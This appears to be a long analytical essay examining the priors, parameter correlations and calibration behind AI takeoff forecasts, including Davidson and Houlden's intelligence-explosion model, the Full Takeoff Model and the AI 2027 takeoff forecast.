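There is good reason to think the gap exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI will first match human researchers by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable, while still needing far more data than a person to learn a new skill. But that argument doesn't give the size of the gap in compute.

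### Seven gains beyond human learning

For the second step, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which learning could be more efficient than a human's.

| Source of gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | People don't live long enough to train their brains fully |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | An expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused study |
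| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Excellent teaching material speeds up learning |
| Fewer physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Signals in the brain are slow, and synapses only respond to nearby ones |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | People differ widely in ability |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Evolution searches blindly |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | People have to communicate through language |
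| Total | | 4 to 14 | |

The first gain has the widest range and the most explicit calculation behind it. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 pieces of text for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which are roughly equivalent to parameters, but at one data point a second it takes in only 10^9 in thirty years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. Extrapolating the Chinchilla results suggests that training with a better balance of data and parameters could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. The brain may follow quite different rules, so Davidson and Houlden allow a range of 1 to 5 orders of magnitude.

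They also made a rough calculation for human variation, estimating that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is equivalent to about 30 IQ points. By that estimate, 100 points would be equivalent to 10 times the computation. Most of the other ranges are supported by an argument that some gain should exist, but by little evidence of its size.

Some of these gains may also be hard to get. Forethought points out that developers have improved their data mainly by collecting what human experts already know. Beyond the level of the best experts, AI would have to create better examples than any that exist. This could slow progress without changing the limit.

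### Adding the ranges together

The low ends of the seven ranges add up to 4 and the high ends to 14. But the total only reaches 14 if all seven gains are at their maximum. If each gain is uniform in orders of magnitude and they all rise and fall together, the total is uniform from 4 to 14. If they are independent, high values of some usually offset low values of others. The total then has a mean of 9, and its variance is the sum of the squared widths divided by 12:

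$$\sigma^2=\frac{4^2+0.5^2+2^2+1.5^2+0.5^2+1^2+0.5^2}{12}=2$$

The distribution has a standard deviation of 1.4 and a 90% range of about 6.7 to 11.3. Adding an independent gap of 2 to 6 between AI and human learning gives a median of 13 and a 90% range of about 10 to 16.

Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and that some gains might be counted twice, so they cut the top from 14 to 10. Half of the resulting range, 4 to 10, lies below 7. If the seven gains were independent, the total would have only an 8% chance of being below 7 and a 26% chance of being above 10. Their prior therefore has much more probability at the low end than their list implies, and less at the high end.

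Double counting is a reasonable worry, but it would lower the middle of the distribution as well as the top. One way to allow for it is to shrink the independent total in proportion, so that 4 to 14 becomes 4 to 10. Including the gap to human learning then gives a median of 11, the same as in the published prior, and a 90% range of about 8.6 to 13.4.

The estimates of these gains are probably partly correlated. Slow signals in the brain have little to do with the quality of textbooks, but the estimates of both came from the same interviews and reviews, and people who are too cautious about one gain are likely to be too cautious about the others.

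### The dispute over the upper bound

When Davidson opened the paper to public discussion, a critic asked why better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300, or 3 million. The critic argued that known physical limits barely constrain this number, and asked why the gain from better data should stop at 300. The critic also worried that the equations and the simulation made the forecast look far better supported than it was, and that casual readers would be misled.

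Davidson meant the range of 3 to 30 to cover every improvement that the other items had missed. He had added it after a reviewer pointed out that there could be more improvements, because leaving it out would have biased the estimate downward. He conceded that the true uncertainty was much greater than in the simulation, and that it was fair to want a much wider range and so more probability on very dramatic explosions. He also removed the word "exactly" from a sentence about how dramatic the explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork.

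He did defend the method, arguing that the model is only four lines of code, so readers can see how each guess affects the result and substitute their own. He also argued that if the distance to limits is very uncertain, the size of an explosion is too, and a model should reflect that. He thought the interviews had provided some evidence as well, because they turned up several large improvements on the brain when they might have turned up none.

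This is a good defense of building the model, but it doesn't answer the question about 3 million. A list of plausible improvements is evidence that the limit is at least some distance away. To justify an upper bound, we would need a reason to think larger gains are unlikely, and nobody has offered one for most items on the list.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden then found that the high ends summed to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 that the paper had originally given. Davidson corrected the sum, which raised the total by a factor of 100, but left the cut-off at 10 for the main results. The cut-off therefore seems to be a separate judgment that depends little on the seven items.

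Finnveden also doubted that 14 was extreme. By his rough estimate, the cost of transistors had improved by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. As a comparison, he calculated that computers could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching the physical minimum for the energy needed to erase a bit of information. That calculation concerns hardware, so it can't put a bound on software, but it is a rare case in which physics provides a number for how far technology could surpass biology.

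Davidson and Houlden give one historical reason to doubt such large gains. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Finnveden objected that this shows how much less compute a fixed level of ability came to need, whereas the estimate of 4 to 10 is about how much more ability a fixed amount of compute could produce. There is probably less room to reduce compute than to increase ability, since no software could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single step. Davidson agreed that this weakened the historical argument against a high limit.

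Even the historical rate of AI software progress is poorly known. Epoch AI reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of yearly progress by nearly a factor of ten.

### Raising the ceiling

After Finnveden's correction, Davidson raised the limit on the gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 and reran the simulation. The new limit is the corrected sum of 14, plus 2 in case some of the ranges were too low. With the gap to human learning included, the total distance would then run from 6 to 22.

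| Amount of progress | With a limit of 10 | With a limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years in one year | About 60% | Little change |
| Ten years in one year | About 15% | About 25% |
| Fifteen years in four months | About 0 | About 10% |

Davidson called the higher limit reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

Finnveden used the paper's online tool to work out why the results respond so differently. Three years of progress is well below the ceiling even at the lowest draw, 6, so the ceiling hardly matters. If *r* stayed at 1, three years of progress in one year would require an initial speed-up of more than 6, because software supplies only half of ordinary progress. Under the prior, the speed-up has a 60% chance of exceeding 6. The fall in *r* as software approaches the ceiling lowers the probability of three years of progress in one year by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

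For ten years of progress in one year, Finnveden changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the simulation | Chance of ten years in one year |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | About 60% |
| *r* starts at 3.6 in every run | About 60% |
| *r* stays constant until software reaches the ceiling | 33% |
| None (published result) | 18% |

With no ceiling, the result is roughly the probability that *r* is above 1. With *r* starting at 3.6, it is roughly the probability that the ceiling is more than ten years away. If both conditions must hold and they are independent, the probability is about 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, close to the 33% he found.

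The remaining drop, from 33% to 18%, comes from how *r* declines. Finnveden suggested that a run needs some margin on both conditions, perhaps a ceiling at least 11 years away and an *r* of at least 1.5. Under the priors, these have a 50% and a 40% chance, which multiply to 20%. The same shortcut works for Davidson's rerun, where the ceiling is between 6 and 22 years away. The chance of at least 11 years is then 69%, and 69% of 40% is 27%, close to the rerun's result of about 25%.

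The algebra of the model also shows why the ceiling matters so much in fast runs. If *r* starts at $r_0$ and falls in a straight line to zero, it drops below 1 once software has covered a share $1-1/r_0$ of the distance. For the median $r_0$ of 1.2, this is one sixth of the way. With 11 years of progress available, software progress starts to slow down after less than two of them. For an $r_0$ of 3.6 it keeps accelerating for 72% of the way. Adding up the acceleration until that point gives the peak pace as a multiple of the starting pace:

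$$2^{\,pN\left(1-\frac{1+\ln r_0}{r_0}\right)}$$

Here *N* is the number of software doublings between full automation and the ceiling. The assumptions about past progress imply eight doublings for each year of progress. With *p* at 0.3, the peaks are as follows:

| Starting *r* | Ceiling at 6 | Ceiling at 11 | Ceiling at 16 | Ceiling at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 59 | 270 |
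| 3.6 | 39 | 820 | 17,000 | 670,000 |

The distance to the ceiling appears in the exponent, so its effect is small when *r* starts near 1 and very large when *r* starts high. The largest numbers are hard to believe. At 820 times the starting pace, with the median initial speed-up, software would double every 20 minutes.

Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption that *r* declines in a straight line could easily be wrong in either direction. Davidson gave the example of an *r* that starts at 4 with a ceiling 15 orders of magnitude away. In the model, *r* stays above 1 for the first 11, but in reality it might drop below 1 after only a few. It might also hold steady until software is within one order of magnitude of its limit, which would make the result close to the 33% in Finnveden's table.

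An earlier model used something close to that second assumption. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated when transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, would arrive. It projected a steady improvement in algorithms up to a limit, with the formula

$$A=l\left(1-e^{-v/l}\right)$$

where *v* is the efficiency that the past trend would give and *l* is the limit. When the trend reaches a tenth of the limit, *A* is 9.5% of the limit, so there is almost no slowdown before the last order of magnitude.

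Epoch AI had no data on the limit either. It polled its own staff and fitted a lognormal prior for the number of orders of magnitude, with a median of 5.2 and an 80% range of about 2.2 to 12. This estimate isn't directly comparable to the range of 6 to 16, because Epoch AI was estimating how far the compute needed for a fixed level of performance could fall. Its numbers look much lower, even though they start from 2023 rather than from full automation.

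### Does a wider prior on *r* produce extreme speeds?

If modelers widen their priors because they know little, the extra width alone could make extreme speeds highly probable. The prior on *r* is a good test case. A more cautious modeler could keep its shape and its median of 1.2 but set the bounds a factor of ten either side of the median, at 0.12 and 12.

| Threshold | Chance that *r* is higher, bounds 0.4 to 3.6 | Chance that *r* is higher, bounds 0.12 to 12 |
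|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 74% |
| 1 | 58% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 17% | 34% |
| 3.6 | 0 | 26% |

The chance that progress accelerates at all falls slightly, but 26% of the probability for *r* now lies above the old maximum and another 26% lies below the old minimum. The chance that *r* exceeds any other given threshold also moves toward 50%.

The suspicion is correct for *r* itself, but the effect on the forecast is much smaller. Finnveden's shortcut estimates the chance of ten years of progress in one year by multiplying the probability that *r* is above 1.5 by the probability that the ceiling is at least 11 years away. Widening the prior on *r* raises the first probability from 40% to 45%, which raises the forecast from 20% to about 23%. Raising the ceiling, as Davidson did, adds about ten points. A very high *r* makes software reach its limit sooner,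 but it can't add progress beyond that limit.

Very wide priors also increase the chance of almost no takeoff. With *r* below 0.4, each doubling would take at least 37% longer than the last if *p* is 0.3, and progress would soon return to an ordinary pace. The published prior excludes this, while the wider one gives it about a one in four chance. Some researchers who estimate how many civilizations exist in the galaxy defend wide priors for a similar reason, because narrow ones can hide a real chance that the number is close to zero.

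### The hard bound and thirtyfold progress

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as in the early 2020s and potentially more than ten times as fast, but "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift."

The third conclusion follows from the prior on the distance to limits. Thirty years of progress in one year would require software to improve by 30 orders of magnitude, and the prior stops at 16. The probability of even 17 years of progress is therefore zero, whatever values the other parameters take. Davidson and Houlden give essentially this explanation, and they add that their model underestimates both tails because it leaves out radical changes in how AI works. But the simulation provides no extra support for the conclusion, because it only reproduces a bound that they chose by judgment.

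A prior without a hard bound can still make extreme progress unlikely. Suppose a modeler keeps 6 and 16 orders of magnitude but treats them as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal prior. The chance that the limit is more than 30 orders of magnitude away is then about one in 11,000. Anyone who is really 90% sure of the range from 6 to 16 can therefore keep the conclusion with or without a hard bound. But people who say they are 90% sure of a range are usually wrong much more than 10% of the time.

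### How often the truth falls outside a stated range

*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes an experiment in which people estimated unknown quantities and gave ranges that were supposed to contain 90% of the true values. The ranges for their first estimates contained only 30% to 34%, depending on the estimation method. One method was Fermi estimation, which means breaking a quantity into parts and estimating each one separately. It made almost no difference to how often the ranges were right. This is relevant to the distance to the limits of AI software because a list of seven gains is a Fermi estimate.

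Professionals also misjudge their own uncertainty. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time, and they did worst when the market was most uncertain. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that professional economic forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors fairly well for horizons of up to a year, but not for longer ones.

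The people in these studies could learn from experience, since executives find out every year what the market did. People who guess at the limits of AI software have never seen such a guess proved right or wrong, so their ranges are probably no better calibrated. However, none of these studies tested guesses of that kind.

If forecast errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that contains the truth 36% of the time should be about 2.7 times as wide, and the 90% ranges in the Fermi experiment should be about four times as wide. Adding up the endpoints of the seven gains partly makes this correction, because the middle 90% of a uniform range from 4 to 14 is twice as wide as the 90% range for independent gains. But after Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10, the middle 90% is only about 1.2 times as wide.

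The next table compares several priors for the distance to limits. The "widened" lognormal has the same median as the one above it, but a spread 2.7 times as large on the logarithmic scale.

| Prior on the distance | Median | Chance above 10 | Chance above 16 | Chance above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 to 16 (published) | 11 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent gains and gap, no cut | 13 | 95% | 5% | 0 |
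| Uniform, 6 to 22 (Davidson's rerun) | 14 | 75% | 38% | 0 |
| Lognormal, 90% between 6 and 16 | 9.8 | 47% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Lognormal, widened | 9.8 | 49% | 27% | 9% |

Widening the lognormal hardly affects the chance of having ten years of progress available, but it raises the chance of having more than thirty from practically nothing to 9%. Making thirty years of progress in a single year would still be less likely, because *r* would also have to be above 1. Even the largest initial speed-up in the model, a factor of 32, gives only 16 years of progress a year if the pace stays constant. With the published prior on *r*, the chance that more than thirty years are available and *r* is above 1 is about 5%, and some of those runs would still be too slow. If the paper's stated range is about as overconfident as the executives' forecasts, that alone could give a probability of a few percent to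 an outcome that the paper rules out within the current paradigm.

A modeler who raises the upper bound to allow for overconfidence should lower the lower bound too, because most of the ranges that missed the true value in the Fermi experiment were too high. The widened prior gives a 7% chance that software has less than three years of progress left after full automation, a possibility the published prior also rules out.

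## The Full Takeoff Model and correlated parameters

A simulation needs a prior for each parameter and a rule for how the parameters are correlated. If values that make takeoff faster tend to be drawn in the same runs, extreme takeoffs become more common even though each prior stays the same. Davidson had already addressed this problem in the Full Takeoff Model, which he published in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Epoch AI wrote the model's code.

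### The effective compute gap

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. This period starts earlier than the takeoff he and Houlden modeled in 2025, which begins when AI research is fully automated.

The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight was possible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders. A comparison with human brains points to a much smaller gap. A 10% bigger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points,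 so by an extreme extrapolation a brain ten times as big would add about 120 points, and that might take only one or two orders of magnitude more training compute. But this comparison doesn't account for AI being very good at some tasks long before it can do others.

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, calculations per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, which would cross the gap in 8 years. The full model, which includes more bottlenecks, gives 12 years without any help from AI and 5 years when AI automates a growing share of the research.

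Davidson estimated the returns to research from past spending. Each doubling of cumulative spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about five doublings of calculations per dollar. He gave about a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate, at least for a while, on a fixed stock of chips. The 2025 prior on *r* implies a 58% chance.

For nearly every parameter he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. The prior puts half its probability between the conservative value and the best guess and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, and it is log-uniform within each range. The best guess is therefore always the median, even when the range is lopsided. The probabilities still depend on which variable the prior is log-uniform in. With a best guess of 4 orders of magnitude and bounds of 1 and 8, the chance of a gap below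 2 is 17% if the prior is log-uniform in compute, but 25% if it is log-uniform in the number of orders of magnitude.

### One changed prior

Davidson made an exception for the compute needed to train, with 2020 algorithms, AI that can do every cognitive task. He adapted this parameter's prior from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors." According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), that report started from how much compute it would take to train the human brain. The prior's median was about 10^36 calculations. Because some researchers thought this was far too high, he published a second, "aggressive" simulation with a median of about 10^31. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the standard simulation drew 10,000 sets of parameter values, and the aggressive one differed only in this prior.

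| Result | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Takeoff time, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff time, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff time, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| World output doubles over 4 years before it doubles in 1 | 74% | 49% |

The last row uses AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, and its figures come from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*. Interpolating between the published percentiles puts the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 15% in the standard simulation and 30% in the aggressive one. Changing the prior on how hard full automation is to reach therefore roughly doubled that chance, although the prior on the gap was the same in both simulations.

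A low requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 calculations, and AI revenues suggested that AI could not yet automate even 1% of the economy. The model assumes that getting from 1% to 20% of tasks takes half as many orders of magnitude as the gap, which runs from 20% to 100%. The requirement must therefore exceed the largest run so far by at least one and a half times the gap. This limits the gap to about 7.7 orders of magnitude if the requirement is 10^36, and to about 4.3 if it is 10^31.

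Davidson enforced this by redrawing the other parameters whenever a run implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. In the standard simulation, the redrawing lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. It amounts to a small Bayesian update, because a fact about the present rules out some combinations of gap and requirement, even though no data measure the gap itself. A modeler can use this method on other unanchored parameters if the model implies something about the present.

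If full automation needs relatively little compute, AI companies can also cross much of the gap just by spending more, devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. If it needs a great deal, they will probably have raised that share as far as they can before the gap begins.

All the takeoff times in the table are conditional on full automation by 2100. According to the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website, this happened in 89% of the standard runs. The percentiles exclude the other 11%, including the runs where AI gets stuck partway to full automation.

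### How the forecasts have fared

AI has improved much faster than the model projected. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* compares the model's inputs with later measurements by Epoch AI and finds that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. A gap of four orders of magnitude takes ten years to cross at 2.5-fold growth but 3.7 years at 12-fold, even if AI contributes nothing further to its own progress.

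Correcting the growth rates moves the central forecast for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. The update also assumes, based on tests and interviews, that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowers the compute requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 calculations, much closer to the median in the aggressive simulation. With both changes, the model forecasts full automation in 2028. The update's final average forecast, which allows for limits on spending, is about 2030.

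Much of the original error came from a parameter that data could anchor. Most measurements available to Davidson showed AI software doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years to be conservative. Better measurements corrected this assumption within two or three years. Epoch AI later estimated that efficiency triples every year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months.

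No such correction is available for the effective compute gap. The update calculates the new requirement from Davidson's original estimate that AI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to all of them, so any error in that estimate carries over to the new date.

### Rank correlation and copulas

Davidson correlated many of the parameters and named three correlations as the most important:

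| Parameters | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong | If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on chips probably will too |
| Compute requirement and effective compute gap | Medium | If full automation needs some very expensive form of training, AI could probably do 20% of tasks with much less |
| Compute requirement and growth of investment | Medium | A lower requirement means that investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster |

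The requirement and the gap rise together, while a higher requirement goes with slower growth in investment. All three correlations therefore group fast assumptions with fast ones and slow with slow, which makes both very short and very long takeoffs more common. Davidson later thought he had probably set the correlations too high and so made the tails too extreme. But his priors never went outside the conservative and aggressive values, which made the tails too thin.

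The documentation is inconsistent on this last point. The instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* code treat the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would leave 10% of the probability outside them. Davidson's account is probably the better guide to the published simulations, since Epoch AI describes the code as work in progress. The results also changed between versions. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

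The code takes its correlations from a spreadsheet tab of *rank* correlations. To calculate the most common kind, Spearman's, one ranks the runs by each parameter and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Unlike the ordinary correlation between the parameters themselves, this doesn't change when a modeler takes the logarithm of a parameter or raises it to a positive power. In an example from Socket's software package *copula-wrapper*, two normally distributed variables have an ordinary correlation of 0.8, which falls to about 0.6 when one of them is converted to a lognormal.

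A common way to impose rank correlations is a copula, which is a joint distribution for percentiles. A theorem from 1959 by the mathematician Abe Sklar states that any joint distribution of two quantities can be written as

$$F(x,y)=C\big(F_1(x),F_2(y)\big)$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ give each quantity's percentile and *C* is the copula. A modeler can therefore choose the priors first and decide afterwards how they vary together. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend the copula that underlies the multivariate normal distribution. For a rank correlation of $\rho_s$, the computer draws two values from bell curves with an ordinary correlation of

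$$\rho=2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\rho_s}{6}\right)$$

and converts each one to a percentile. It then looks up that percentile in the prior. Suppose that the two draws are 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations above average, which are the 84th and 69th percentiles. Under the 2025 priors, this run would have an *r* of 2.5 and a distance to limits of 12.9 orders of magnitude.

The modeler still has to estimate the correlation. Clemen and Reilly suggest asking an expert to suppose that one quantity is at its 70th percentile and then to guess the percentile of the other. If the expert guesses the 60th, which is half as far from the median, the rank correlation is 0.5. For takeoff parameters, this is another judgment made without data, and it has to be made for many pairs. The correlations must also be consistent with each other. If A has a correlation of 0.8 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.8 with C,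 the correlation between A and C can't be below 0.28.

Even when the correlation is fixed, the choice of copula affects how often both parameters take extreme values. Suppose two randomly chosen runs rank in the same order on both parameters two-thirds of the time. The chance that both parameters are in their top 5% is 1.2% under the normal copula and 2.2% under the Gumbel copula, which makes high values cluster. If the parameters were independent, it would be 0.25%.

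### Drawing *r* and *p* independently

Davidson and Houlden (2025) drew *r* and *p* independently. This makes *p* and β correlated, because *r* equals *p*/β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

The size of that correlation follows from the priors. A log-uniform prior whose upper bound is *k* times its lower bound has a standard deviation of $\ln k/\sqrt{12}$ on the natural-log scale. The bounds of *r* differ by a factor of 9 and those of *p* by a factor of 4, so the standard deviations are 0.63 and 0.40. Since $\ln\beta=\ln p-\ln r$,

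$$\sigma_\beta=\sqrt{0.63^2+0.40^2}=0.75,\qquad \mathrm{corr}(\ln p,\ln\beta)=\frac{0.40}{0.75}=0.53$$

A modeler who saw *p* and β as the basic quantities might draw those two independently. With the same spreads, the standard deviation of ln *r* would rise from 0.63 to

$$\sqrt{0.40^2+0.75^2}=0.85$$

There would still be a 58% chance that *r* exceeds 1 and about a 40% chance that it exceeds 1.5, but there would now also be an 11% chance that it exceeds 3.6, which the published prior rules out. High values of *r* would also tend to come with high values of *p*. This would make fast runs more extreme, because doubling *p* squares the factor by which progress speeds up at its peak.

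Davidson and Houlden defend their procedure in an appendix to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their best evidence, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, bears directly on *r*. If the evidence shows that *r* is 2 and the simulation draws a high *p*, then β must also be high, or the run would contradict the evidence. They concede that a more sophisticated method is possible but expect it would make little difference to the main results.

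This is a good argument about λ, the part of *p* that reflects duplicated work. The computer vision data behind the estimate narrowed *r* far more than they narrowed λ or β separately, so a simulation that drew λ and β independently would lose most of that information.

The argument is weaker for α, the weight on labor. If compute and research staff grew at the same rate in the past, *r* equals α times λ/β, the measured ratio of growth rates. Since *p* equals λα, an error in α moves *r* and *p* in the same direction. Davidson and Houlden avoid this correlation only if they are right that growth in compute contributed little to past progress.

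An error in α would also affect the initial speed-up. In their simple economic model, the speed-up is $30^{\lambda\alpha}\times30^{\alpha}$, with one factor for 30 times as many researchers and the other for 30 times the speed. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, as in their median case, three values of α give these results:

| Weight on labor (α) | Initial speed-up | *p* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
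| 1/2 | 15 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 2/3 | 38 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If the weight on labor is a third, about where Ho and Whitfill put it, AI gives a modest boost and progress then slows down. If it is two-thirds, AI gives a very large boost and progress accelerates. Drawing the parameters independently mixes these cases, so it probably produces too few runs at either extreme. If half of the variance in ln *p* comes from uncertainty about α, the correlation between ln *p* and ln *r* should be about 0.3. It would be simpler to draw α, λ and the ratio λ/β and calculate the other parameters from them.

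### How much dependence can matter

Suppose that an extreme takeoff requires two conditions, each with a probability of 60%. If they are independent, the chance of both is 36%. If they always occur together, it is 60%. The lowest possible value is 20%, because each condition fails 40% of the time, and even if they never fail together, at least one fails in 80% of cases. For any two conditions with probabilities *a* and *b*,

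$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which hold for every copula (Hudson & Thames, financial software documentation). The next table adds two intermediate cases, using the normal copula with rank correlations of −0.5 and 0.5.

| Chance of each condition | Lowest possible | Correlation −0.5 | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Highest possible |
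|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 44% | 60% |
| 50% and 40% | 0 | 12% | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| 10% and 10% | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The row with 50% and 40% is Finnveden's shortcut for ten years of progress in one year. In that row, a modeler could get any joint probability from 0 to 40% without changing the prior on either *r* or the ceiling. Dependence changes the joint probability by the largest factor when both conditions are unlikely. A correlation of 0.5 raises it by about a fifth in the top row but more than triples it in the bottom row.

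### Should high returns and distant limits go together?

Davidson and Houlden think it plausible but unlikely that software is more than ten orders of magnitude from its limits *and* that returns stay favorable until it nears them. How unlikely this combination is depends on whether the two conditions have a common cause.

There is some reason to think that *r* starts higher when the ceiling is further away. If today's algorithms are far from the best possible ones, researchers should have more improvements left to find, and many of these may be easy. In the 2025 model, *r* falls during each run as software approaches the ceiling, but Davidson and Houlden drew the starting value of *r* independently of the distance to the ceiling.

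Their assumption of a straight-line decline implies only a weak link between the starting *r* and the remaining distance. If *r* is 1.7 today and software covers three orders of magnitude before full automation, the starting *r* is 1.13 when 6 orders of magnitude remain and 1.43 when 16 remain. That difference is small compared with the prior's range of 0.4 to 3.6, so it would produce a correlation of about 0.1.

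The link could also be weak because a distant limit may be hard to approach. Davidson and Houlden suggest that many orders of magnitude of improvement might require huge experiments that nobody has the compute to run. Returns would then fall early, however far away the limit was. The correlation could even be negative. If the limit is fixed and returns are high, researchers will have covered more of the distance to it before full automation, leaving less to cover afterwards.

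The modelers' errors are a separate source of correlation. The same few people judged how to adjust *r* and how far software is from its limits, and someone who is too optimistic about one is likely to be too optimistic about the other. A modest positive correlation therefore seems more reasonable than none. A rank correlation of 0.3 would raise Finnveden's 20% to about 25%. That increase is roughly half the ten points the forecast gained when Davidson raised the ceiling.

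## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast and priors on waiting times

Few people have a feel for a quantity like *r*, so a prior on it is hard to check against experience. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) put priors on something easier to picture, the time human researchers would need to get from one AI milestone to the next without AI help. They then divided these waiting times by an assumed speed-up from AI. Their forecast supplements AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which a company automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year.

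### From human-only years to calendar months

The forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. The speed-up at each milestone is the number of weeks of unaided software progress that can be made in one week with AI's help. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance on either side.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
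| Superhuman coder | Match the company's best coder on AI research, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, each 30 times as fast | 5 | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 (80% range 1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the same for all of AI research | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beat the best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the company's median researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
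| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best professional by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

Estimating the human-only years means imagining a company that has built a superhuman coder but isn't allowed to use it for research. The company keeps the same staff and chips, and it can't train anything with more compute than it used to train the coder.

To estimate the wait between the first superhuman coder and the first superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases. They gave a 15% chance that the coder would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that it would only need new training environments, which would take people about two years. They gave a 30% chance that it would need environments and much more compute, and a 30% chance that it would need the solution to an unsolved scientific problem, and guessed about five years for each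 of these two cases. They then replaced the three cases that involve a wait with a single lognormal prior with a median of four years.

The speed-up grows during each gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate it exponentially, so halfway between 5 and 25 it is about 11. If a gap takes *H* human-only years and the speed-up rises from $v_0$ to $v_1$, the calendar time is

$$t=H\,\frac{1/v_0-1/v_1}{\ln(v_1/v_0)}$$

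For the gap between coder and researcher, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25)/ln 5, or 0.4 years. The whole path looks like this:

| Gap | Human-only years | Speed-up | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 |
| Total | 118 | | 10.3 |

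The path reaches superintelligence in January 2028. The simulation's median is later, in April 2028, because when waits have long upper tails, the median of the total is usually higher than the sum of the medians. The 80% range runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

The speed-ups are guesses too. For the superhuman researcher, two methods that relied on surveys of AI researchers gave 26 and 24. A third method, which multiplied the effects of several improvements, gave 417, and Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside because it felt too high. They chose 25, which is near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, with only 9% of the probability above it. One reason their figure is so high is that every copy of a superhuman researcher has to be as good as the company's best human.

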